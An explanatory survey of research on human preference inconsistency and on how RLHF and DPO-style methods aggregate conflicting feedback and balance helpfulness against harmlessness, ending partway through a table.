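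Models fitted to different sessions would disagree somewhat even if a person's rule never changed, because 60 answers are not enough to recover the rule exactly. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a participant who always applied a fixed rule, such as favouring the patient who had waited longer and using the other attributes only to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of this participant agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement found in real people could come from the fitting. The researchers take the rest as evidence that people change their decision rule between sessions, but it might also come from people who keep the same rule and sometimes make mistakes, which the simulated participant never did.

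### Simpler rules and shifting rules

A later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions about two days apart. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, of whom 132 finished all five. People who drop out may be less careful than those who stay, so the results could understate how unstable the public's choices are.

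The patients now had eight attributes. Each session again contained 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session. In two of the six, one attribute favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the other four, equal numbers of attributes favoured each patient. Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six comparisons and was clearly lower for the two with the seven-to-one split.

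For model instability, Keswani and colleagues corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the result is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Stability was slightly lower for sessions further apart in time (a correlation of −0.12).

The researchers then split the participants at the median of each measure, which put 147 people in the more stable half on both measures and 153 in the less stable half on both. Another 49 were in the more stable half for their answers but the less stable half for their models, and 55 had the opposite pattern, so the two measures classified about a quarter of the sample differently. A median split classifies about half of any group as less stable, however stable its members are, so these numbers describe participants only relative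 to each other.

To see whether people's rules became simpler, the researchers calculated the entropy of the attributes' importance, −Σ p ln p, where p is each attribute's share of the total. Entropy is 0 if one attribute decides everything and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. In both groups with stable answers, it fell from session to session as people relied more on the attribute that mattered most to them. It stayed fairly high among people with unstable answers and stable models. It was highest in the group that was unstable on both measures, where the attributes' importance changed a lot between sessions without settling into a simpler pattern. These changes may be random, since careless answers make the fitted weights vary even if the person's values stay the same. This group also answered faster than people with unstable answers and stable models.

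Instability makes people harder to predict. Models each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the group that was unstable on both measures than in the group that was stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's choices together, but this model made more errors than the individual models in every group. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict a random choice.

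For the group that was unstable on both measures, models trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. Random answers cannot easily explain this. If people had kept the same rule and made mistakes at a constant rate, the models' error rate would have stayed level, so either people's rule changed or they made mistakes more often over time.

### Reflection or fatigue

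Suppose a participant considers five attributes in the first session and only years of life gained in the last. She may have decided on reflection that the other attributes should not matter, or she may have grown tired of the survey and picked the easiest attribute to compare. An AI system should follow her later choices if she changed her mind, but her earlier ones if she was tired.

Keswani and colleagues cite research supporting both explanations. Mental fatigue can lead people to focus on a few attributes, but people also often form their preferences while making choices, starting with a complicated rule and simplifying it with practice. Both processes can produce the same sequence of choices, so researchers could not tell them apart by training a model on those choices or by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. Response times are ambiguous too, because a quick answer can come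 from boredom or from a settled view. A long break might help, since a tired person would be more likely than someone with a settled view to go back to weighing several attributes.

The study covered a period of days, and preferences may change more over months or years. It also did not involve an AI system that might change what its users want.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Interviews can uncover reasons that people's choices don't show. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews in which 20 Americans thought aloud about three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs came from the controversial questions in the two-week study.

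Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise did not give each extra unit of an attribute equal weight. Three counted only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Several cared about waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A weighted sum of the raw numbers misrepresents these views because, for example, it gives the step from one dependent to two the same value as the step from none to one. An analyst can correct this by scoring dependents as 0 for none and 1 for any.

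Interactions between attributes are harder to handle. Two participants thought that dependents mattered only if the dependents or the patient were young. As with the park and the swimming pool, the analyst could define a new attribute, such as the number of young children who rely on the patient, but would have to know to look for the interaction.

Other participants ignored small differences. One looked first at years of life gained and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close. This rule can lead to circular choices. Suppose "close" means a gap of up to four years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 13 and has one, and C would gain 16 and has none. The rule favours A over B and B over C because of their dependents, but it favours C over A because their years differ by six. No utility function can represent these choices, however the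 analyst defines the attributes.

Six of the 20 interviewees were unsure of some decisions, and some of these six thought more information about the patients might change their minds. After choosing a patient, one added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Four changed their opinions during the interview, including one who said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A fitted model may predict a 50% chance of either choice both for someone who is torn between two patients and for someone who sees no reason to prefer either.

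*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) responds to these findings with models that can learn how a person transforms each attribute before comparing the patients. The paper reports high accuracy and more insight into people's reasoning than standard models. Part of the evidence comes from simulated decision makers programmed with rules from the interviews. Each answered 1,000 comparisons, far more than most real participants would tolerate. This test shows that the method can recover such rules when data are plentiful, but it is weaker evidence about how well the method works for a person who has answered 60 questions.

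### Indecision in people and language models

All the participants in the repeated surveys had to pick a patient. McElfresh and colleagues, who showed that a coin-flip option changes the balance of votes, give an example of what forced choices can hide. If two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four, people overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker, but most flip a coin if they are allowed to. An analyst who saw only the forced choices would overestimate how much the public cares about one drink a week.

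People may choose the coin because the patients seem too similar, because both seem to deserve the kidney, or because each is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues turned these explanations into formulas and tested them on 106 people who had used the coin at least once in 40 questions. None worked for everyone. The formula based on small differences fitted best for 27% of participants, and the one based on two deserving patients for 21%. A neural network that provided no explanation fitted best for 28%. The formula for conflict between attributes fitted best for nobody, but it represented only one version of the idea, in which a person chooses a patient only if that patient is better on every attribute.

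Dickerson and colleagues tested nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they seldom chose to flip the coin, far less often than people did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most, but still much less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "I need more information" made little difference overall. The models agreed with people on the easy questions from the two-week study, but on the controversial ones they often favoured the patient fewer people chose. Newer models may behave differently.

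The researchers also trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people. The best model's accuracy on further answers rose from 45% to 66% when coin flips were allowed. The trained models did flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Part of this failure was due to the test's design, because the models received descriptions of the patients but not of the person answering, so they could not know who tended to be indecisive. People also waver on close calls, which makes individual coin flips hard for any model to predict.

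### Incomplete preferences

Someone who cannot choose between two patients may consider them equally deserving or may be unable to rank them, in which case her preferences are incomplete.

A small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. Suppose patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, patient B would gain 10 years and has two, and a participant prefers neither. If A would gain 21 years instead, she thinks A's claim is stronger but still cannot choose between them. No single utility function fits these judgments, because if A and B had equal utility at first, the extra year would have put A ahead, and if their utilities differed, she would have had a preference to begin with.

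A set of utility functions can represent her indecision. Suppose she gives one point for each year of life and is sure only that a dependent is worth between three and eight points. Patient A then has 20 points and patient B has between 16 and 26. She prefers one patient only if that patient wins at every value in the range, so she still couldn't choose if A's score rose to 21. She would prefer A only if A stood to gain more than 26 years in total.

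By contrast, when two otherwise identical patients differed by only one drink a week, most people flipped a coin. They either treated the difference as too small to matter or refused to let it decide. This does not fit a single utility function well either. If three drinks count the same as four, four the same as five, and so on, then three must count the same as 40, which few people would accept.

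Some hesitation is compatible with a utility function. In an experiment by Gerasimou (2021), *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, 138 people saw 50 sets of consumer goods and could choose more than one item from each. Most came close to maximising a utility function with ties, typically more than three of them. A single function may therefore work well for shopping if people can say that they like two things equally. The two-week study and the interviews suggest that moral choices are less orderly.

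Incompleteness could also explain why the wording of a question affects people's answers so much. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses experiments in which direct choices and matching questions, like the one about the tenant's rent, give systematically different results. One interpretation is that people often have no clear preference until they have to answer a question. Researchers may still assume completeness because it keeps the mathematics simple.

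### What to do with changing answers

Averaging repeated answers works well if the person has a fixed preference and makes independent mistakes. For example, if someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, it will be the majority answer in five attempts about 98% of the time. But if she changed her mind halfway through, the average describes neither her old view nor her new one. Averaging over many people has a similar limit when opinion is almost evenly divided. On the hard question described at the start, patient A received 52.9% of all choices, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that this narrow lead is not secure when answers are so unstable.

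Using only a person's latest answer assumes that later judgments are better. That is reasonable if the person has been learning, but not if they have been getting tired. If the changes are random, using only the latest answer discards the earlier ones for no benefit. Keswani and colleagues mention training methods that give recent choices more weight and others that tolerate random errors. To choose between them, a developer has to know why the person's answers changed.

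Asking for reasons could supply that knowledge if people can describe their reasoning accurately, but the interviews give reason to doubt that they can. Many participants said that assigning weights to attributes best described their approach, yet they could not give precise weights, and their explanations included many thresholds and exceptions. Some described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided. Discussion also changed some people's opinions, so using the results means treating the view a person holds after discussion as the one that counts. Interviews are also expensive, and the researchers suggest adding short ones to a survey. Reserving these for close decisions would make sense, because a participant could see her conflicting answers and say which one she stands by.

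Letting people answer "cannot decide" means they do not have to state a preference they lack, but an analyst still has to interpret the answer. Counting it as half a vote for each patient assumes that the respondent sees them as equal. If she needs more information, the system should get it, and if she thinks that nobody should make such a choice, a lottery may be closer to her wishes. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care about the outcome even if the respondent is indifferent.

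## Mixed feedback: one reward model trained on people who disagree

The kidney researchers knew which participant had given each answer, so they could look for disagreement and inconsistency. Developers who train a chatbot on a large pool of comparisons often discard this kind of information. A well-known example is HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless"). Each entry contains a conversation with an AI assistant, two possible final replies and a choice between them. People chose the more helpful and honest reply for half of the data and the less harmful one for the other half.

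Suppose a user asks which tools would cut down a stop sign. Someone judging helpfulness picks the reply that lists the tools, and someone judging harmlessness picks the refusal. If developers train one reward model on both kinds of judgment, its training data will contain contradictory choices and no information about why they differ.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgment but is not given to the model that learns from that judgment. In HH-RLHF, the hidden context is the standard the annotator applied when comparing replies. Elsewhere it may be the annotator's identity, the day of the week or a random mistake.

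### Standard training ranks by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training combines the conflicting judgments by Borda count, the voting rule that WeBuildAI used to combine its participants' rankings. For n options, the Borda count of option a is

BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum, over every option b, of P(a chosen over b)

where a comparison of an option with itself counts as half a win. It is the average share of comparisons that the option wins. The theorem states that one option gets a higher learned score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

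The proof relies on the fact, seen in the kidney survey, that at the best fit of the Bradley–Terry model each option's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Let s(c) be the fitted score of option c, and let f(t) be the average of 1 / (1 + exp(s(c) − t)) over all options c, which is the share of comparisons the model predicts an option with score t will win. At the best fit, f(s(a)) = BC(a) for every option a. Since f always rises with t, an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

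The theorem has several conditions:

- There are enough data for the recorded proportions to match those in the population.
- The pairs are a uniformly random sample, so every option faces the same opponents.
- The model can give each option any score, independently of the others.
- A best fit exists. If one option always wins, its ideal score is infinite, and a small penalty on large scores solves this.

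Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation of RLHF to a 1929 article by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They also explain that the rule favours responses that most people find acceptable against most alternatives over responses that some people love and others hate. Critics of Borda count complain that it rewards blandness. Many developers first reduce several people's labels to a majority vote. Training then instead ranks responses by how many of the others they beat by majority, which is known as the Copeland rule.

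### How the option with the lower average can win

Like the kidney scores, Borda count ignores how much people care. Suppose two options have these utilities:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of users | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20% of users | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.92 |

If everyone picks the option worth more to them, A wins 80% of comparisons. A's learned score is then higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, even though B has the higher average utility. Reinforcement learning magnifies this difference, and with the same settings as in the example of short and long answers, the trained model would produce A about a million times as often as B. Compared with getting B, most users gain 0.1 in utility and the rest lose all of theirs.

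Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families pay for college. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This slightly improves the answers for most users and seriously harms the few who need the money.

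No other algorithm can reliably fix this using the same comparisons. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the other half. B has the higher average. If B is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, A has the higher average. Both populations split 50/50 between A and B, so an algorithm that uses only their choices must give the same answer for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Standard training does rank options correctly by average value in some cases, for example if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same normal distribution for every option.

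Borda count can also depart from majority rule. In another example from the paper, option A has a value of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, B has a value of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and C has a value of 2 for everyone. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and B beats C with 90%. A has the highest average value and wins every majority vote, but B has the higher Borda count, 0.60 to 0.57, because it beats C by a wider margin than A does. If C were left out of the data, A would have the higher Borda count.

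The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developers happened to include. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Each near-copy of C adds another comparison in which B does better than A. Halpern and colleagues also describe a correction from 2025 that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires developers to define how similar two responses are.

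### Why annotators can gain by misreporting

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Suppose 60 annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, A, C. If they all answer honestly, A wins 80% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. But if the 40 choose C over A, although they think C is worse, A's share falls to 60% while B's stays at 70%, and B gets the highest score.

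If the other 60 retaliate by choosing C over B, A wins again with 60%, but C comes second with 50%, even though it is everyone's true last choice. This manipulation needs a coordinated group, since one annotator among thousands changes very little. But it would be hard to detect, because each false answer looks like an ordinary difference of taste.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a first remedy. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, which is meant to show how the judgment varies with the hidden context. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and assumes a normal distribution. It then gives the probability that a person chooses a over b as

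Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A second version spreads the probability over ten evenly spaced scores. If people disagree about a response, training should widen its distribution.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, after increasing the conflict between its two labelling standards. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness half are attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the helpfulness half are innocent. A reward model can therefore use the prompt to predict which standard applies. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with them.

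They then collected 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts. "Cautious" means the researchers compared replies by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution.

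| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

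Predicting a distribution made the results slightly worse until the researchers added caution. The best cautious model cut failures from 47 pairs to 25 but lowered accuracy by two points. The new models also revealed that the data were mixed. In the version that predicts a normal distribution, replies explained 0.53 of the variation in scores after training on both halves, against 0.89 after training on helpfulness alone and 0.77 on harmlessness alone.

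The test used a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and replies from 2023 chatbots. It measured how reward models scored finished replies and did not involve training a chatbot on those scores, so it is weak evidence of how easily users can trick current systems. Developers who still have the labels can also train a separate reward model for each objective.

Cautious scoring doesn't always protect minorities. Suppose a reply includes information about grants that is very useful to 20% of users and slightly annoys the other 80%. The predicted distribution of the reply's value is wide, so cautious scoring lowers its score even though its average value is high.

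### Reward models that contradict everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that a reward model can score every response independently. Real reward models can't, because the same parameters have to score all responses, including ones that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, asked what this restriction does to two axioms of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences:

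- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it should get the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the scores should follow that ranking.

They studied reward models that score each response as a weighted sum of fixed features, with learned weights. Fitting such a model with the Bradley–Terry formula, or with any of a broad class of similar methods, can violate both axioms. In an example adapted from their proof, two thirds of people value length and warmth equally, and one third dislike length and don't care about warmth.

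| Response | Length | Warmth | Value to majority | Value to minority | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −0.0001 |

Both groups prefer D to C, but the best-fitting weights, about 0.35 for length and 0.17 for warmth, rank C above D. The weights depend mostly on the other five pairs, which the two groups disagree about. C and D are so similar that ranking them wrongly barely increases the error that training minimises.

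The mistake hardly matters here because nobody would notice the difference between C and D. The theorem proves that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common or large. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. They offer an alternative that satisfies both axioms. It ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, as far as a linear model can express that order without reversing a unanimous preference.

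Real reward models are more flexible than a weighted sum, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for some simple neural networks. Changing the data works better. A linear model respects unanimity under the paper's assumptions if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the differences are all the same size, though it can still contradict a consistent majority. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that unanimity becomes rare as the number of annotators grows, so the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness.

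Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much a linear model must be corrected to satisfy the axioms. They add a correction to each response's score and keep the total correction as small as possible. New responses have no corrections, so only the linear part can be used to score them. On a dataset of real preferences, a version of the method designed for using the linear part alone produced only about 16% fewer violations than the standard linear model. Violations therefore also occur outside constructed examples.

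### How much average utility can training lose?

The examples so far assumed that people always choose the option worth more to them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that each user's choices follow a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which an option's score is its utility to that user, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a number k. The higher k is, the more closely choices follow utility. This can change the result of the 80/20 example. At k = 1, the majority choose almost at random because they barely care, while the minority choose B 73% of the time. B then wins about 53% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. At k = 10, A wins 58%. A overtakes B at about k = 5. Inconsistent choices therefore give some information about how strongly people feel, but less as k rises.

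Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. In the 80/20 example, choosing A gives a ratio of 0.92/0.80, or 1.15. Other populations can do much worse. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

This bound is about 1.08 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. The proof uses a small minority who value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, and a majority who value the special option at 0 and everything else at some tiny amount. With the right group sizes, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the data can't be used to identify the special option, even though it has by far the highest average utility.

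RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, and it never exceeds the square of the limit. When the policy has to stay close to the starting model, the distortion can grow exponentially with k.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. Without using a reward model, it looks for a policy whose responses people would choose at least half the time, on average, over those of any other policy equally close to the starting model. If majority preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes several responses. With only two options and no requirement to stay close to the starting model, Nash learning picks the majority's choice, as RLHF does, so it would also select A at k = 10.

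These worst-case results assume that every user has the same k and that users' utilities share a common scale, which no set of choices can verify. The exponential result also requires the comparisons to include responses that the starting model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses match the starting model's output.

A system can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) present a method that achieves the same limit on distortion for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. The system must know which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08,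 compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test somewhat favours the new method, because Nash learning had to serve everyone the same mixture of coffees.

### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, reject the average as a goal. They prove that training with a single reward model serves a group less well than training a model for that group alone. The guaranteed minimum size of this gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks. In an experiment with film reviews, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. A model trained with a single reward model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

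Their alternative assumes the population has a fixed number of groups. An algorithm alternates between estimating which group each comparison came from and refitting a reward model for each group. Reinforcement learning then maximises the lowest of the groups' expected scores. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this outperformed existing methods on GPT-2 and on Tulu 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the 80/20 example, it would choose B if it recovered the true utilities, because the worst-off group gets 0.9 from B and 0 from A.

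Different groups' preferences are hard to recover from mixed feedback. Halpern and colleagues discuss proofs that one comparison per person can't show which option serves the worst-off better, even in simple linear models. A 50/50 split could come from an indifferent population or from two camps with strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under certain conditions, since they show which opinions go together. Developers who want to protect minorities should therefore at least record which comparisons came from the same annotator. Even then, Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so someone has to decide how one group's score of 3 compares with another's.

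The goal itself is also open to dispute. Suppose 99% of users value option A at 1 and the rest value it at 0.4, while everyone values option B at 0.5. The rule picks B, which halves the benefit for 99% of users to give the other 1% an extra 0.1.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers would rather preserve disagreement than resolve it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a set of reward models that should split in the same proportions as the population on every pair of answers. If 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, 60% of the models should score the short answer higher. The method doesn't need people's names or predefined groups. The paper proves that a small set is enough, because the number of models needed for a given average error is at most proportional to one divided by that error.

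Developers could train one policy for each reward model and pick among them at random, a form of distributional pluralism, or they could show the user several answers. Shapira, Xiong and Singh report in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that the learned models differ in meaningful ways and match the observed proportions better than a single deterministic reward model.

Matching the proportions still doesn't identify real points of view. If half of people prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, the two halves may be the same people or may not overlap at all, so a set of models could match both proportions and still combine the preferences wrongly. Matching proportions also doesn't capture how strongly people hold their preferences. In the 80/20 example, four fifths of the models would favour A, however little the majority cared.

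*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) models variation in the strength of preferences. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO turns a difference in score into a choice probability using one fixed sensitivity for all the data, much like k above. MixDPO replaces this number with a distribution and learns its shape during training, so it can treat some choices as firm and others as weak.

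The researchers tested MixDPO on HH-RLHF and two datasets with more varied annotators. The largest reported gain over DPO was 11.2 percentage points, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the responses of a 2.8-billion-parameter model. On PRISM, a dataset from more than 1,500 people, MixDPO also fitted the choices of demographic groups better when each group counted equally. Gains were largest where the estimated variation in preference strength was greatest. The researchers used HH-RLHF as the relatively uniform comparison because it has no information about its annotators' backgrounds. This fits with Siththaranjan and colleagues' finding, before they relabelled HH-RLHF, that the prompts already reveal much of the difference between its two halves.

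MixDPO infers how strong a preference is from patterns in the choices. The sensitivity can vary but is always positive, so the method can't reverse the majority's choice on a pair considered alone. If it were trained only on the 80/20 example, it would still rank A above B.

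## Helpfulness against harmlessness: language models with an adjustable trade-off

Developers who train separate reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in HH-RLHF can choose how much weight to give each. No single balance suits everyone. For example, a crime novelist may want fewer refusals than a school. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to adjust the balance, ideally without training a new model for every user.

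### A limit on harm

An early method, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), sets a limit on harm instead of giving it a weight. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

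The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, with higher costs for more harmful answers. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the researchers used the safety labels to set one. Training treats zero as the cost of an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, so unsafe answers should score above zero and safe ones below.

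The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can while

average cost + d ≤ 0

where d is a number that developers can raise to make the limit stricter. A multiplier, λ, enforces the limit. The policy maximises average reward minus λ times the left-hand side. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm costs the policy more. When the policy is safely under the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. In the earlier table of four assistants, a rule that harmlessness must be at least 6 would select version B, because it is the more helpful of the two versions that qualify.

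Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave many harmful answers. On their test prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The multiplier was only partly responsible, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

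They also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the final value of λ should lead to the same policy, so the advantage of Safe RLHF may come mostly from finding a good value automatically.

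The limit applies only to the average cost. With d at zero, a policy passes if nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, because the average is −0.1. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay under the limit but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee even the average, and offers a version that meets its safety limit with high probability. Both methods fix the balance during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

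### Many balances from several models, or from one

The most direct way to offer a choice is to train a separate copy of the model for each weight vector, running RLHF on the weighted sum of the reward scores. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, did this for eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 2, which took about 102 GPU hours. The method assumes that developers know in advance which weights people will want and that a weighted sum represents those wishes. Nonlinear scalarisation does not require the second assumption.

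Rewarded Soups (2023) trains one specialist model for each objective and takes a weighted average of their parameters, the numbers inside the network. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, a parameter of 0.2 in the helpful specialist and 0.6 in the harmless one becomes 0.3. Training two specialists took 18.5 GPU hours in the same tests, and changing the weights requires no further training. The specialists must have the same architecture and starting point. The method also assumes that averaging parameters blends behaviour in the same proportions, but nobody trains or checks the blended models.

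A related method, Multi-Objective Decoding (2024), instead blends the specialists' predictions for each next word. This has a better theoretical basis, because under the RLHF objective, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards has log-probabilities equal to the weighted average of the specialists' log-probabilities, plus a constant. This result is exact for whole responses but only approximate word by word. Every specialist has to run for each word, which makes the system slower or more expensive to use.

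Rewards-in-Context (2024) needs only one model. Developers score existing responses with the reward models, add the scores to the prompts, and train the model to reproduce the responses. A user can then ask for a response with, for example, a high helpfulness score and a moderate harmlessness score. Training took 20.1 GPU hours in the tests by Lee, Cho and Park. Developers must know the range of each reward and have a rule that converts weights into target scores. Training also does not reward the model for doing better than its examples, so it is unclear what the model would produce if asked for a higher score than any of them received.

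### DPO: training without a reward model

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the cost of these methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that MixDPO modifies, avoids it by using the earlier formula for the best policy under the RLHF goal. With π₀ as the starting model and r as the reward, a response y has the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

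r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another. For a chosen response y₁ and a rejected response y₂,

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = βd, where d = log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))

The log-probability margin d measures how far training has shifted the policy from the starting model towards the chosen response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). DPO adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the data as well as possible, so the policy also serves as the reward model.

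### MODPO: adding a second objective

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to several objectives. Their method is called multi-objective direct preference optimisation, or MODPO. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the total reward is a weighted sum, so the policy's margin must equal the weighted sum of the two reward margins:

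βd = w × (helpfulness margin) + (1 − w) × m

Here m is the harmlessness margin, which comes from a reward model trained beforehand. The helpfulness margin is unknown, but the equation can be solved for it:

z = (1/w)(βd − (1 − w)m)

This z is the helpfulness margin that the policy implies. The training data record which response people found more helpful, so MODPO uses z in the Bradley–Terry formula where DPO uses βd. If w is 1, the two methods are identical.

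Suppose βd is 1 and m is 2, which means that the response people found more helpful is also safer. At w = 0.5, harmlessness contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and accounts for the policy's entire margin. That leaves z = 0, which implies that people find the two responses equally helpful. But people found one more helpful, so training raises that response's probability further. At w = 0.8, harmlessness contributes only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and z is (1 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.75. The policy already reflects some of the preference for helpfulness, so training changes it less.

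The table also includes the case where the more helpful response is less safe (m = −2). The last column shows how strongly one comparison pushes the policy towards the more helpful response, as a multiple of β. This multiple is the predicted chance of the opposite choice divided by w.

| Harmlessness margin m | Weight w on helpfulness | z | Predicted chance of the recorded choice | Push towards the more helpful response |
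|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
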